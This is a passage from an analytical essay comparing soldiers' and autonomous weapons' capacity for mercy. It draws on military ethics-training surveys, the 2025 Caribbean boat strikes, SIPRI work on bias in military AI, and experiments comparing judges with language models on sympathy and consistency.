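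Even an accurate firing rate wouldn't measure mercy. It counts the soldiers who fired at some point in a battle, whereas mercy concerns what a soldier does with a particular enemy in his sights. Imagine two platoons of 30. In the first, 27 men fire during the battle, but each of them also has an easy shot at five enemies who have dropped their rifles, and spares one. In the second, 24 men lie in a ditch and never fire, while the other six shoot everyone they see. The first platoon spares a fifth of the unarmed men it could easily have killed and the second spares nobody, although the first has a firing rate of 90% and the second only 20%.

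Soldiers also fire at places where they can't see anyone, to keep the enemy's heads down. Sharkey cites an estimate that American forces in Vietnam fired more than 50,000 bullets for every soldier they killed. Most of those shots can't have involved a decision about whether to spare someone the shooter could see. And a rifleman may not fire because his weapon has jammed, he has been ordered to wait or he has no target.

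Heller's figure doesn't show that one soldier in ten refuses to kill people he could lawfully kill, as Heller takes it to. If it did, it would weaken his own argument. Assuming enemies encountered soldiers at random, roughly one enemy in ten would survive an encounter that would otherwise have killed him, which is more mercy than most of its defenders have claimed. Marshall's figure would imply far more still if the men who didn't fire were being merciful, but there is no good reason to think that most of them were.

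If any of Grossman's story is true, it suggests that training can change how readily a soldier shoots. It would then be unwise to rely on enemy soldiers' natural reluctance to kill, because their army can weaken it through training. But an army that can train soldiers to shoot more readily may also be able to train them to hold back.

### Two strikes at sea

In 2025 American forces began attacking boats that the US government said were carrying drugs. On 2 September they hit a boat in the Caribbean with 11 people aboard. Two of them survived the first attack and clung to the wreckage until a second one killed them. Just over six weeks later, on 16 October, American forces struck a semi-submersible vessel and killed two of the four people aboard. This time a helicopter picked up the survivors, and the United States sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador.

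Lawyers disagree about which law applied. The Trump administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and may treat the crews as combatants. Many international lawyers respond that drug smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack, so there was no armed conflict and the rules for police applied. Police may not kill suspects who pose no immediate threat to life, so on this view even the first missile was unlawful.

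The administration's own position doesn't make the second September attack lawful either, at least on the usual reading of IHL. Shipwrecked people who attempt nothing hostile are *hors de combat*, and the Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Defenders of the attack said that the men were trying to right the boat and might have carried on with the delivery, and that the purpose was to sink what remained of the boat. Their defence depends on the claim that two men holding on to a capsized hull were still taking part in the fighting, which is hard to accept.

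Sparing the shipwrecked is therefore a duty rather than mercy, but the contrast between September and October still supports critics who doubt human restraint. If the same armed force can kill survivors one month and rescue them the next, people can't safely rely even on the restraint that the law demands, and optional restraint is unlikely to be more reliable.

The difference between September and October is weaker evidence for replacing soldiers. Senior commanders decided what to do about the survivors, not exhausted riflemen who had just lost a friend. Admiral Frank Bradley ordered the second attack in September with a video feed in front of him and nobody shooting back. Commanders at that level would still give orders if the weapons were autonomous. The difference may also have come from new instructions rather than anybody's mood.

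### Training soldiers to hold back

A defender of human discretion can accept most of this and reply that armies have not tried very hard to teach restraint. In late 2007, the general commanding one American division in Iraq responded to the results of the second survey by ordering ethics training for everyone under him. Warner and colleagues studied its effect on a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers who were halfway through a 15-month deployment with a lot of fighting.

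The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Senior officers taught the leaders below them, who taught the next level down, and so on down to every private. Soldiers discussed short film clips in small groups with the people they fought beside. One clip, from *Platoon*, shows a unit searching a village just after a serious clash with the enemy. Another, from *Black Hawk Down*, shows soldiers trying to work out whether a child is a combatant. The leaders had a script, and the planners encouraged them to relate it to what their unit was facing.

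The researchers used the 2007 survey answers of 397 randomly chosen soldiers from the brigade as a baseline. Three months after the training, they put the same questions to a new random sample of 500 soldiers, of whom 421 agreed to answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
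| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Met ethical situations they didn't know how to handle | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

These are big changes for an hour or so of discussion. The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, because so few soldiers admitted it in either survey. The share who said their unit ignored the rules of engagement hardly changed, from about 3% to 2.6%, but it was already too low to fall much.

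The study had no control group, so something other than the training might explain the improvement. Longer experience in Iraq probably doesn't, because Warner and colleagues found that in the wider 2007 survey soldiers who had been there longer behaved worse. The second sample had also seen more combat than the first, which should have increased misconduct. A more troubling possibility is that soldiers who have just heard their commanders condemn mistreatment become less willing to admit it. Soldiers also reported seeing less mistreatment by others, which is some reassurance because that is less embarrassing to report than their own, though a loyal soldier might keep quiet about it too.

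Warner and colleagues also found that combat exposure predicted which soldiers still misbehaved after the training. Each additional combat experience, on a scale from 0 to 45, raised the odds of damaging property or hitting someone by about 7%, even after they allowed for age, rank, depression and post-traumatic stress. Ten more experiences would roughly double the odds. Post-traumatic stress made no difference after they accounted for combat. This makes soldiers' restraint harder to rely on, because the soldiers most likely to misbehave are the ones who do most of the fighting, and an army can't fix that by screening out the mentally ill.

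In 2018 the ICRC published a broader study, Terry and McQuinn's *The Roots of Restraint in War*. It draws on two years of research into eight armed forces and groups, from the Australian army to armed cattle-keepers in South Sudan. For the part about regular armies, the political scientist Andrew Bell studied 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers, interviewing some and giving others imaginary cases to judge.

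In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise a commander whether to attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some learned that the unit's legal officer thought the attack would violate IHL, some that most of the unit thought it unethical, some both, and some neither. Officers' support for the attack fell most when they heard both. Ordinary soldiers responded less to either piece of information. Another experiment varied how many comrades opposed an attack, and found that most of the effect came by the time half of them did. An army that wants restraint may therefore not need to convince everyone.

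A unit can also pull its members towards cruelty. Terry and McQuinn point to violent initiation rituals in the Australian forces, which survived 11 formal investigations between 1971 and 2009. Soldiers may know the rules exactly but care more about what their fellow soldiers think.

Opinions about imaginary attacks are also only indirect evidence of how soldiers act in a real one. The Australian army's officer college tested conduct more directly. It kept cadets short of food and sleep for a week, and instructors then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along. The cadets were shocked when they heard the recordings afterwards, and said the exercise had taught them more than anything else about the need to settle their principles before they reached a battlefield. The college now includes ethics training under similar strain in its programme, and Terry and McQuinn report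 that it makes cadets much more likely to adopt norms of restraint.

Some evidence also comes from real wars. Bell found that American units in Iraq and Afghanistan used less violence against civilians when their officers had received more intensive training in restraint, even after he accounted for the officers' ability as combat leaders. The officers may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what Warner and colleagues found with a different method.

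Later work on American officers is more cautious. *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* surveyed cadets and serving soldiers, and describes them as facing a "trilemma" between protecting civilians, protecting their own side and gaining a military advantage. Training did change their preferences, but it may have to be intensive before soldiers will put civilians' safety ahead of their comrades'. This makes mercy harder to rely on, because a soldier who shows it must accept some risk for the sake of an enemy fighter, who has a much weaker claim on him than a civilian has.

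### Training for duties and training for mercy

None of these programmes tried to make soldiers spare lawful targets, and none of the studies measured whether soldiers did. The claim that training can make mercy more reliable is therefore an extrapolation, and how reasonable it is depends on what soldiers learn.

The ICRC changed its mind about relying on soldiers' values. Its 2004 study advised teaching IHL as a matter of law and orders, because people's moral values shift with the war they are fighting. Its later study, by Terry and McQuinn, concluded that law works better when combined with the values behind it, and that soldiers who see restraint as part of who they are will keep to it when nobody is watching. One Australian soldier told the researchers that "you need to be able to look at yourself in a mirror" afterwards.

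No court will punish a soldier for shooting the man washing in the stream, so fear of a court martial gives him no reason to hold back, but he does have a reason if he thinks that shooting helpless people is beneath him. The training that Terry and McQuinn recommend is therefore more likely than a lecture on the Geneva Conventions to produce mercy as a by-product. It might also produce mercy more evenly, because a soldier's idea of what is beneath him is steadier than his mood. However, the hungry cadets show that this idea isn't very steady until someone has tested it.

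The effects of training will probably fade. Warner and colleagues followed the brigade for only about three months. Terry and McQuinn report that the military adviser David Kilcullen thinks leaders need to repeat the message as soon as they can after a member of the unit is killed or wounded, when soldiers are angriest. An army that did this properly would be asking sergeants to talk their men out of revenge while they were grieving too, which some sergeants can do.

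An army that wanted more than this could order its soldiers not to fire on unarmed men whom they can capture. Their restraint would then be obedience rather than mercy, but that would not matter to an enemy who wanted to live. He would still have reason to doubt that frightened men would follow the order. Warner and colleagues report that 11% of American soldiers in 2006 said their own units bent the rules of engagement. Things other than orders can also make restraint steadier, as the local truces of the First World War show.

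## Whether machines would be fairer and more consistent in use

Heller's comparison favours machines partly because he judges soldiers by experiments on tired, angry and frightened people, but relies heavily on forecasts and manufacturers' figures for machines. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that he should compare flawed soldiers with "autonomous violence as it actually manifests". They borrow the systems theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. On this view, it is pointless to credit a weapon with precision it never achieves in use.

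### What 95% accuracy means

Heller supports his confidence in machine vision with two figures that Schwarz and Renic traced to their sources. The first, 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, comes from the company Malong Technologies' own material. The second, "nearly 95% certainty" in identifying weapons, comes from a promotional video for PatScan, a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Sellers have an incentive to quote their best results, and PatScan's setting differs from a battlefield, where people may be camouflaged.

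Even a weapon that really is 95% accurate can flag more unarmed people than armed ones. Suppose it watches 1,000 people in a town, 20 of whom have guns, and classifies 95% of the armed and 95% of the unarmed correctly. It will spot 19 of the 20 armed people, but it will also mistake 49 of the 980 unarmed people for armed ones, so about 72% of the people it flags will be unarmed. If a soldier got 20% of these decisions wrong, roughly the error rate of the anxious police officers whom Heller cites, he would flag 196 unarmed people. The machine would do better if both figures held in such a town, but nobody measured them in one.

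Schwarz and Renic also list things that make human behaviour hard for software to recognise, including bad weather, poor images, changes of viewpoint and a shortage of violent scenes to train on. Their technical sources date from 2020 to 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. They accept that more data and better hardware will solve some of these problems, yet they call the belief that machines will ever morally outperform soldiers "an article of faith". That goes too far, because current failures don't rule out a better machine. Still, those failures are reason for an army to demonstrate the improvement before it replaces soldiers with machines.

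Their main real-world example is Project Maven, an American programme whose software sifts large amounts of data and nominates targets. A person signs off on each target but may approve as many as 80 an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. This is better evidence about supervisors than about autonomous weapons. It counts against the mixed design, in which a person can stop an attack that the rules allow, because someone with 45 seconds may check the coordinates without noticing that the person on the screen looks about fifteen.

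### Killing without hatred

Suppose engineers fix the technical faults. Heller thinks machines would make war less cruel because they feel no anger. Renic and Schwarz had already argued in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that much of the worst violence in history was cold and organised. Officials sorted people into categories and divided the work among so many people that few felt responsible for the result.

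They explain how this happens with the help of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence:

- *Authorisation*: once a legitimate authority has approved the violence, people stop judging it for themselves. Renic and Schwarz expect operators to defer to a computer in a similar way, because it seems more rational than they are.
- *Routinisation*: when killing becomes a procedure, there are fewer moments at which anybody has to ask whether it is right.
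- *Dehumanisation*: the victims lose their standing as people, and the people who carry out the procedure lose their sense of making choices.

*Crimes of Dispassion* applies this to the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary and a former Ford executive, wanted numbers that would show progress, chiefly the body count. American troops came under pressure to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and almost anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes could count as a suspect.

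Soldiers with rifles did much of this killing, and each of them could have held fire. The example therefore weakens the case for human discretion too, because official incentives overwhelmed it. But an autonomous weapon with the same orders would have made no exceptions.

Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide. They also concede that IHL protects people by category, whatever the soldier in front of them thinks, and that this is one of its strengths. So putting people into categories can't be the whole problem. A weapon that classifies a man as "unarmed, do not attack" saves his life even though it treats him as a data point. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses Kelman's ideas to warn of "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral decisions to machines get worse at making them. That would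 matter most if people still had to decide which categories to protect.

### How a machine comes to favour one group

An autonomous weapon can treat ethnic groups differently even though it feels no hatred. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, examines how this could happen. It defines bias as a systemic, unfair and unintended inclination towards or against certain people.

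Some of the bias comes from the training data. Developers teach a system to recognise targets by showing it examples. If news coverage has produced more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, the system may learn to classify black people as threats. It may also fail to recognise people who were absent from the examples, such as wheelchair users.

The target profile, the description of what the weapon should attack, can also introduce bias. Writing one is fairly simple when fighters wear uniforms, but when they wear ordinary clothes, developers need indirect signs. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, show how these signs can mislead. A system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy in a place where migrant workers commonly use them, or mistake a group of hunters with rifles for a patrol.

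Sensors limit the information the software can use. The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021), which discusses research at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of a group that includes women and children whose faces are partly hidden. A system might classify them all as men of military age. A thermal camera would not show skin colour, but it might not show a child's face either.

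Bias can also develop after an army has started using the weapon. The share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% in peacetime to 30% during a war, so peacetime training data will underrepresent them. SIPRI also warns that a system which learns from its users may pick up their prejudices. In the mixed design, if the person with the stop button spares only members of group A and the weapon learns from those stops, his favouritism could spread to every autonomous weapon the army owns.

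Rules for holding fire can discriminate too. At a SIPRI workshop, experts discussed an imaginary munition that would not attack anyone with their arms above their head. Several pointed out that ways of surrendering differ between cultures. Surrender is also rare, so there are few recordings of it to train on. The munition would apply the same test to everybody and kill people who surrendered in a way it wasn't designed to detect. SIPRI's milder example of indirect discrimination is a prison that serves every prisoner the same meal, regardless of religious diet.

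A rule of mercy could fail in the same way. Suppose the 200 combatants from before, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, are all unarmed. The weapon has a rule against attacking unarmed men, but it recognises that a man is unarmed in 90% of cases in A and only 60% in B, where many men carry walking sticks. It therefore spares 90 from A and 60 from B. The gap of 30 men is the same as with the prejudiced soldiers, who spared 40 and 10, although far more men survive in both groups. Nobody despised group B when writing the rule, so the insult is missing, at least at first. But if the army discovers the gap and leaves it alone because new training data would cost too much, it is weighing lives in B against money in a way it didn't for lives in A.

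A weapon can also spare people by mistake. SIPRI notes that a system trained only on images of male fighters may fail to identify female ones, but doesn't pursue the case because it poses no humanitarian risk. Such a system would still kill men while sparing the women next to them because of their sex, which would be selective mercy if a soldier did it on purpose.

SIPRI based its findings on published work, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. This is good evidence that bias can enter at each stage, but it doesn't include rates of bias for weapons in service, so it can't show whether they would be more biased than soldiers. Bruun and Bo recommend more representative data, though collecting it means more surveillance of local people. They would also restrict autonomous weapons to uses where bias can do little harm, such as attacks on clearly identifiable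 military objects away from civilians. The campaign group Article 36, which published *War criminality* (2022), wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly rather than military vehicles. Either limit would remove most of the danger of bias and leave most decisions about sparing individual soldiers with people.

### Treating like cases alike

Written rules give the same result whenever the conditions are the same, and advocates of rule-based restraint expect machines to be just as consistent. But current AI systems mostly learn from examples. Even a weapon with an ethical governor, which checks each attack against written rules, needs learned software to identify what is in front of it. If two men with empty hands are in the same stream, sunlight on the water beside one of them could make the software detect a rifle, and the weapon would kill only him. The rule would be the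 same for both men, but he would die because of the glare, which is as irrelevant as the sniper's letter from home.

Researchers can test language models' consistency separately from perception by giving every model the same written facts. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions in total. The models' answers varied far less than people's. The three models, like the others in these studies, are older than the best ones now available.

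Machines could vary less than people and still be biased. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that, in sentencing tests, models showed a smaller halo effect than people, meaning that someone's prestige swayed them less. But they showed a larger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of a person because someone has wronged him. Results also differed between models and from one run to the next. A weapon that varied in this way would not be exercising discretion because, as Leveringhaus argued, an unpredictable weapon still has no freedom to hold fire.

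The differences between models can be enormous. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions by five AI systems. Each had to advise whether to break a contract when a more profitable offer came along and the other party could receive full compensation. Without any instruction to act as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Every system calculated correctly when breaking the contract would pay. Telling the models to act as the client's lawyer raised Opus 4.1's figure by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 and left GPT-5's unchanged. (Rizner works for a company that sells legal technology.)

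Two autonomous weapons might each be consistent and still make opposite decisions in the same kind of case. If two brigades bought their weapons from different suppliers, an enemy's survival could depend on which brigade he met, just as it can depend on whether he meets a merciful platoon or a harsh one.

### Judges, students and language models

The closest controlled comparison of human and machine leniency uses a court case about war. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether a precedent, an earlier decision on the same legal issue, supported him.

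Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy points, and didn't mention what sort of man the defendant was. The researchers got the opposite result when they gave the same case to elite American law students, who followed the law and not their sympathies (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making*).

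Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. They tried to make it rule more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. According to a summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), it acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

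Other experiments make the picture of human judges less tidy:

| Who decided | Case | Effect of sympathy | Effect of precedent or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 US federal judges | War-crimes appeal | Large | None detected |
| 91 US law students | War-crimes appeal | Not strong | Strong |
| GPT-4o | War-crimes appeal | None detected | Strong |
| 299 judges in seven countries | International criminal appeal | Estimated as larger than that of precedent | Barely detectable |
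| 61 US federal judges | Car accident | None detected | Weak at best |

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), the study of 299 judges, supports the original finding with a much larger sample. But *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found no sign that sympathy influenced judges in the car-accident case. Perhaps a war criminal's character moves people more than a careless driver's does. Posner has since described the judges in the war-crimes case as influenced "at the margins", which understates a difference of 45%.

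He said this in an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. He also described a follow-up in which judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while the models made no mistakes. Posner suggested that the models' strictness might be a weakness, since students apply the law just as rigidly, and he asked whether his listeners would want law students to be judges.

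Katz and Zamir found that models told to follow the law largely ignored justice and models told to decide by justice disregarded the legal rules, whereas people balanced the two. A weapon told only to follow the law might therefore spare no lawful target, while one told to do justice might ignore the rules that protect prisoners. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, so Posner and Saran's failure to soften GPT-4o may not generalize to every model.

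### From the courtroom to the battlefield

The judges in the war-crimes experiment were safe, had nearly an hour, and belonged to a profession that expects them to ignore whether they like a defendant. If sympathy can sway them anyway, it can probably sway a soldier who has two seconds. This is a reason to expect human mercy to favour people who seem likeable, and soldiers to give other reasons for it afterwards. The experiment didn't test for favouritism by ethnicity or rank.

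The models' results are harder to apply to the battlefield. GPT-4o read a written case, whereas the software in a small flying bomb has to interpret moving images. Even in court, where the facts arrive in writing, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models are not yet fit for judges' use. Sympathy also competed with the law in the appeal, but on the battlefield the law leaves sparing a lawful target optional. The number of people spared by a model that follows the law strictly would therefore depend on its other instructions.

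A better test would show soldiers and a weapon's own software the same footage of lawful targets, vary the targets' ethnicity and whether they were armed, and compare which targets each selected to attack. It would still not reproduce fear, exhaustion and the wish for revenge, the conditions in which Heller thinks machines have their greatest advantage.

### When every weapon makes the same mistake

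Suppose 1,000 soldiers each meet one enemy who ought to be spared, and each soldier independently has a 0.3 chance of sparing him. On average, 300 of these enemies survive. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total usually differs from its average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 14.5. A total below 250 would therefore be extremely unlikely.

Suppose 1,000 weapons that share one rule replace the soldiers, and the rule has a 0.3 chance of being right about this kind of case. All 1,000 men live if the rule is right, and all die if it is wrong. The average number of survivors is still 300, but there is a 70% chance that nobody survives. This correlated error comes from the same consistency that makes rules attractive.

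Real soldiers don't decide independently either, because they obey the same orders and copy the men beside them. In the table, the chance of sparing is still 0.3, but everyone in a group is assumed to do the same thing.

| Who decides together | Average number spared | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate soldiers | 300 | About 15 |
| 100 squads of ten | 300 | About 46 |
| Ten companies of 100 | 300 | About 145 |
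| One shared rule, or one order that everyone obeys | 300 | About 458 |

An army in which a few officers strongly influence how soldiers behave therefore resembles the machines more than the first row suggests. Henry V's order to kill prisoners at Agincourt worked much like a shared rule, except that his knights refused to carry it out. Such disobedience keeps soldiers' decisions from becoming perfectly correlated.

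The average is the same in every row, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer separate soldiers. One might still want to avoid a disaster in which everyone dies, particularly if the rule's mistake concerns one ethnic group. But a shared mistake is easier to correct. If the army notices the problem after 50 deaths and fixes every weapon, 950 men survive even when the original rule was wrong, and the average rises to 965.

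That calculation depends on somebody looking for the mistakes. An army has to investigate when a weapon kills civilians, but these men were lawful targets, and their deaths may appear in the records as successes. To find mistakes of mercy, an army would have to review attacks that had apparently gone well.

It might also buy software from several companies, hoping that the programs would make different mistakes. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would. Three human examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. One examiner disagreed with the other two on some answers, and none of the models reproduced that examiner's marks on those answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.77 among three leading models from different companies and 0.36 among the human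 examiners.

The models did well if the majority was right, but mercy is often the minority view, and a soldier who sees that a rule has gone wrong may be the only one in his unit who does. Models that agree with each other may also disagree with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) found that when three models graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, each followed the human consensus only weakly, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33. It concluded that "reliability is not validity". Rizner's contract experiment shows that models from different companies can also disagree sharply with each other. Before relying on a second supplier, an army would need to find out whether its problem was too much agreement between models or too little.

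### Who sets the rule

A weapon's mercy depends on the few people who write its rule. In a *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will observed that small groups of people write the algorithms, on instructions from even fewer decision-makers. Someone can also set a rule without meaning to. In Rizner's results, an official who picked GPT-5 over Claude Opus 4.1 because it was cheaper would have reversed nearly all the advice.

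Governments sometimes adopt limits stricter than the law requires, and then loosen them. American officials at first justified drone strikes as attacks on confirmed terrorists "at the highest level". Renic and Schwarz describe how those standards slipped as the strikes became routine, until the United States was killing what one journalist called "a never-ending stream of nobodies". Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose substantial reforms. His 2013 guidance limited strikes away from conventional battlefields to people who posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. The Trump administration dropped that condition in 2017, which exposed lower-ranking fighters to attack.

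The condition worked as a rule of mercy for people whom the government believed it could lawfully kill, and it lasted about four years. People flew the drones throughout, but their control of each strike didn't stop the standards from slipping or preserve the stricter policy when a new president disagreed with it. A defender of discretion can answer that a drone crew could still decline a particular shot after 2017, whereas an autonomous weapon would have applied the new policy to everyone at once.

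The best reply from advocates of rules is that outsiders can inspect a rule. Spamann and Klöhn's judges left the defendant's character out of their written reasons, and a soldier who spares only people like himself is unlikely to admit it either. A tester can show a machine the same unarmed man a thousand times, changing only his skin colour or clothes, and count how often it attacks, which no army could do with a soldier. UNIDIR's researchers planned to recommend a gender audit of military AI, and The Global Observatory would have evaluators check whether outcomes also differ by age, race and ability.

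But testing works best on a system that stays the same. Renic and Schwarz point out that learned systems need frequent updates, each of which complicates verification. A weapon might pass every test and then behave differently after retraining on new data. Testers can't rely on its explanations either, because, as Posner said in his lecture, the plausible reasons language models give may not be what produced their decisions. Testers have to rely on what the weapon does, and they can try only the situations they think of.

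Anyone checking a machine's rule of mercy would also need the army's permission. Armies have a decent reason to keep such a rule secret, since the enemy could exploit it, and a bad one, since secrecy lets them drop it unnoticed. An independent inspector with security clearance could check the rule and report any loosening to a legislature without publishing the details. The instrument that states agreed in November 2026 to develop could in principle require similar checks. But governments that oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to let foreigners hold them to a rule of mercy they adopted voluntarily.
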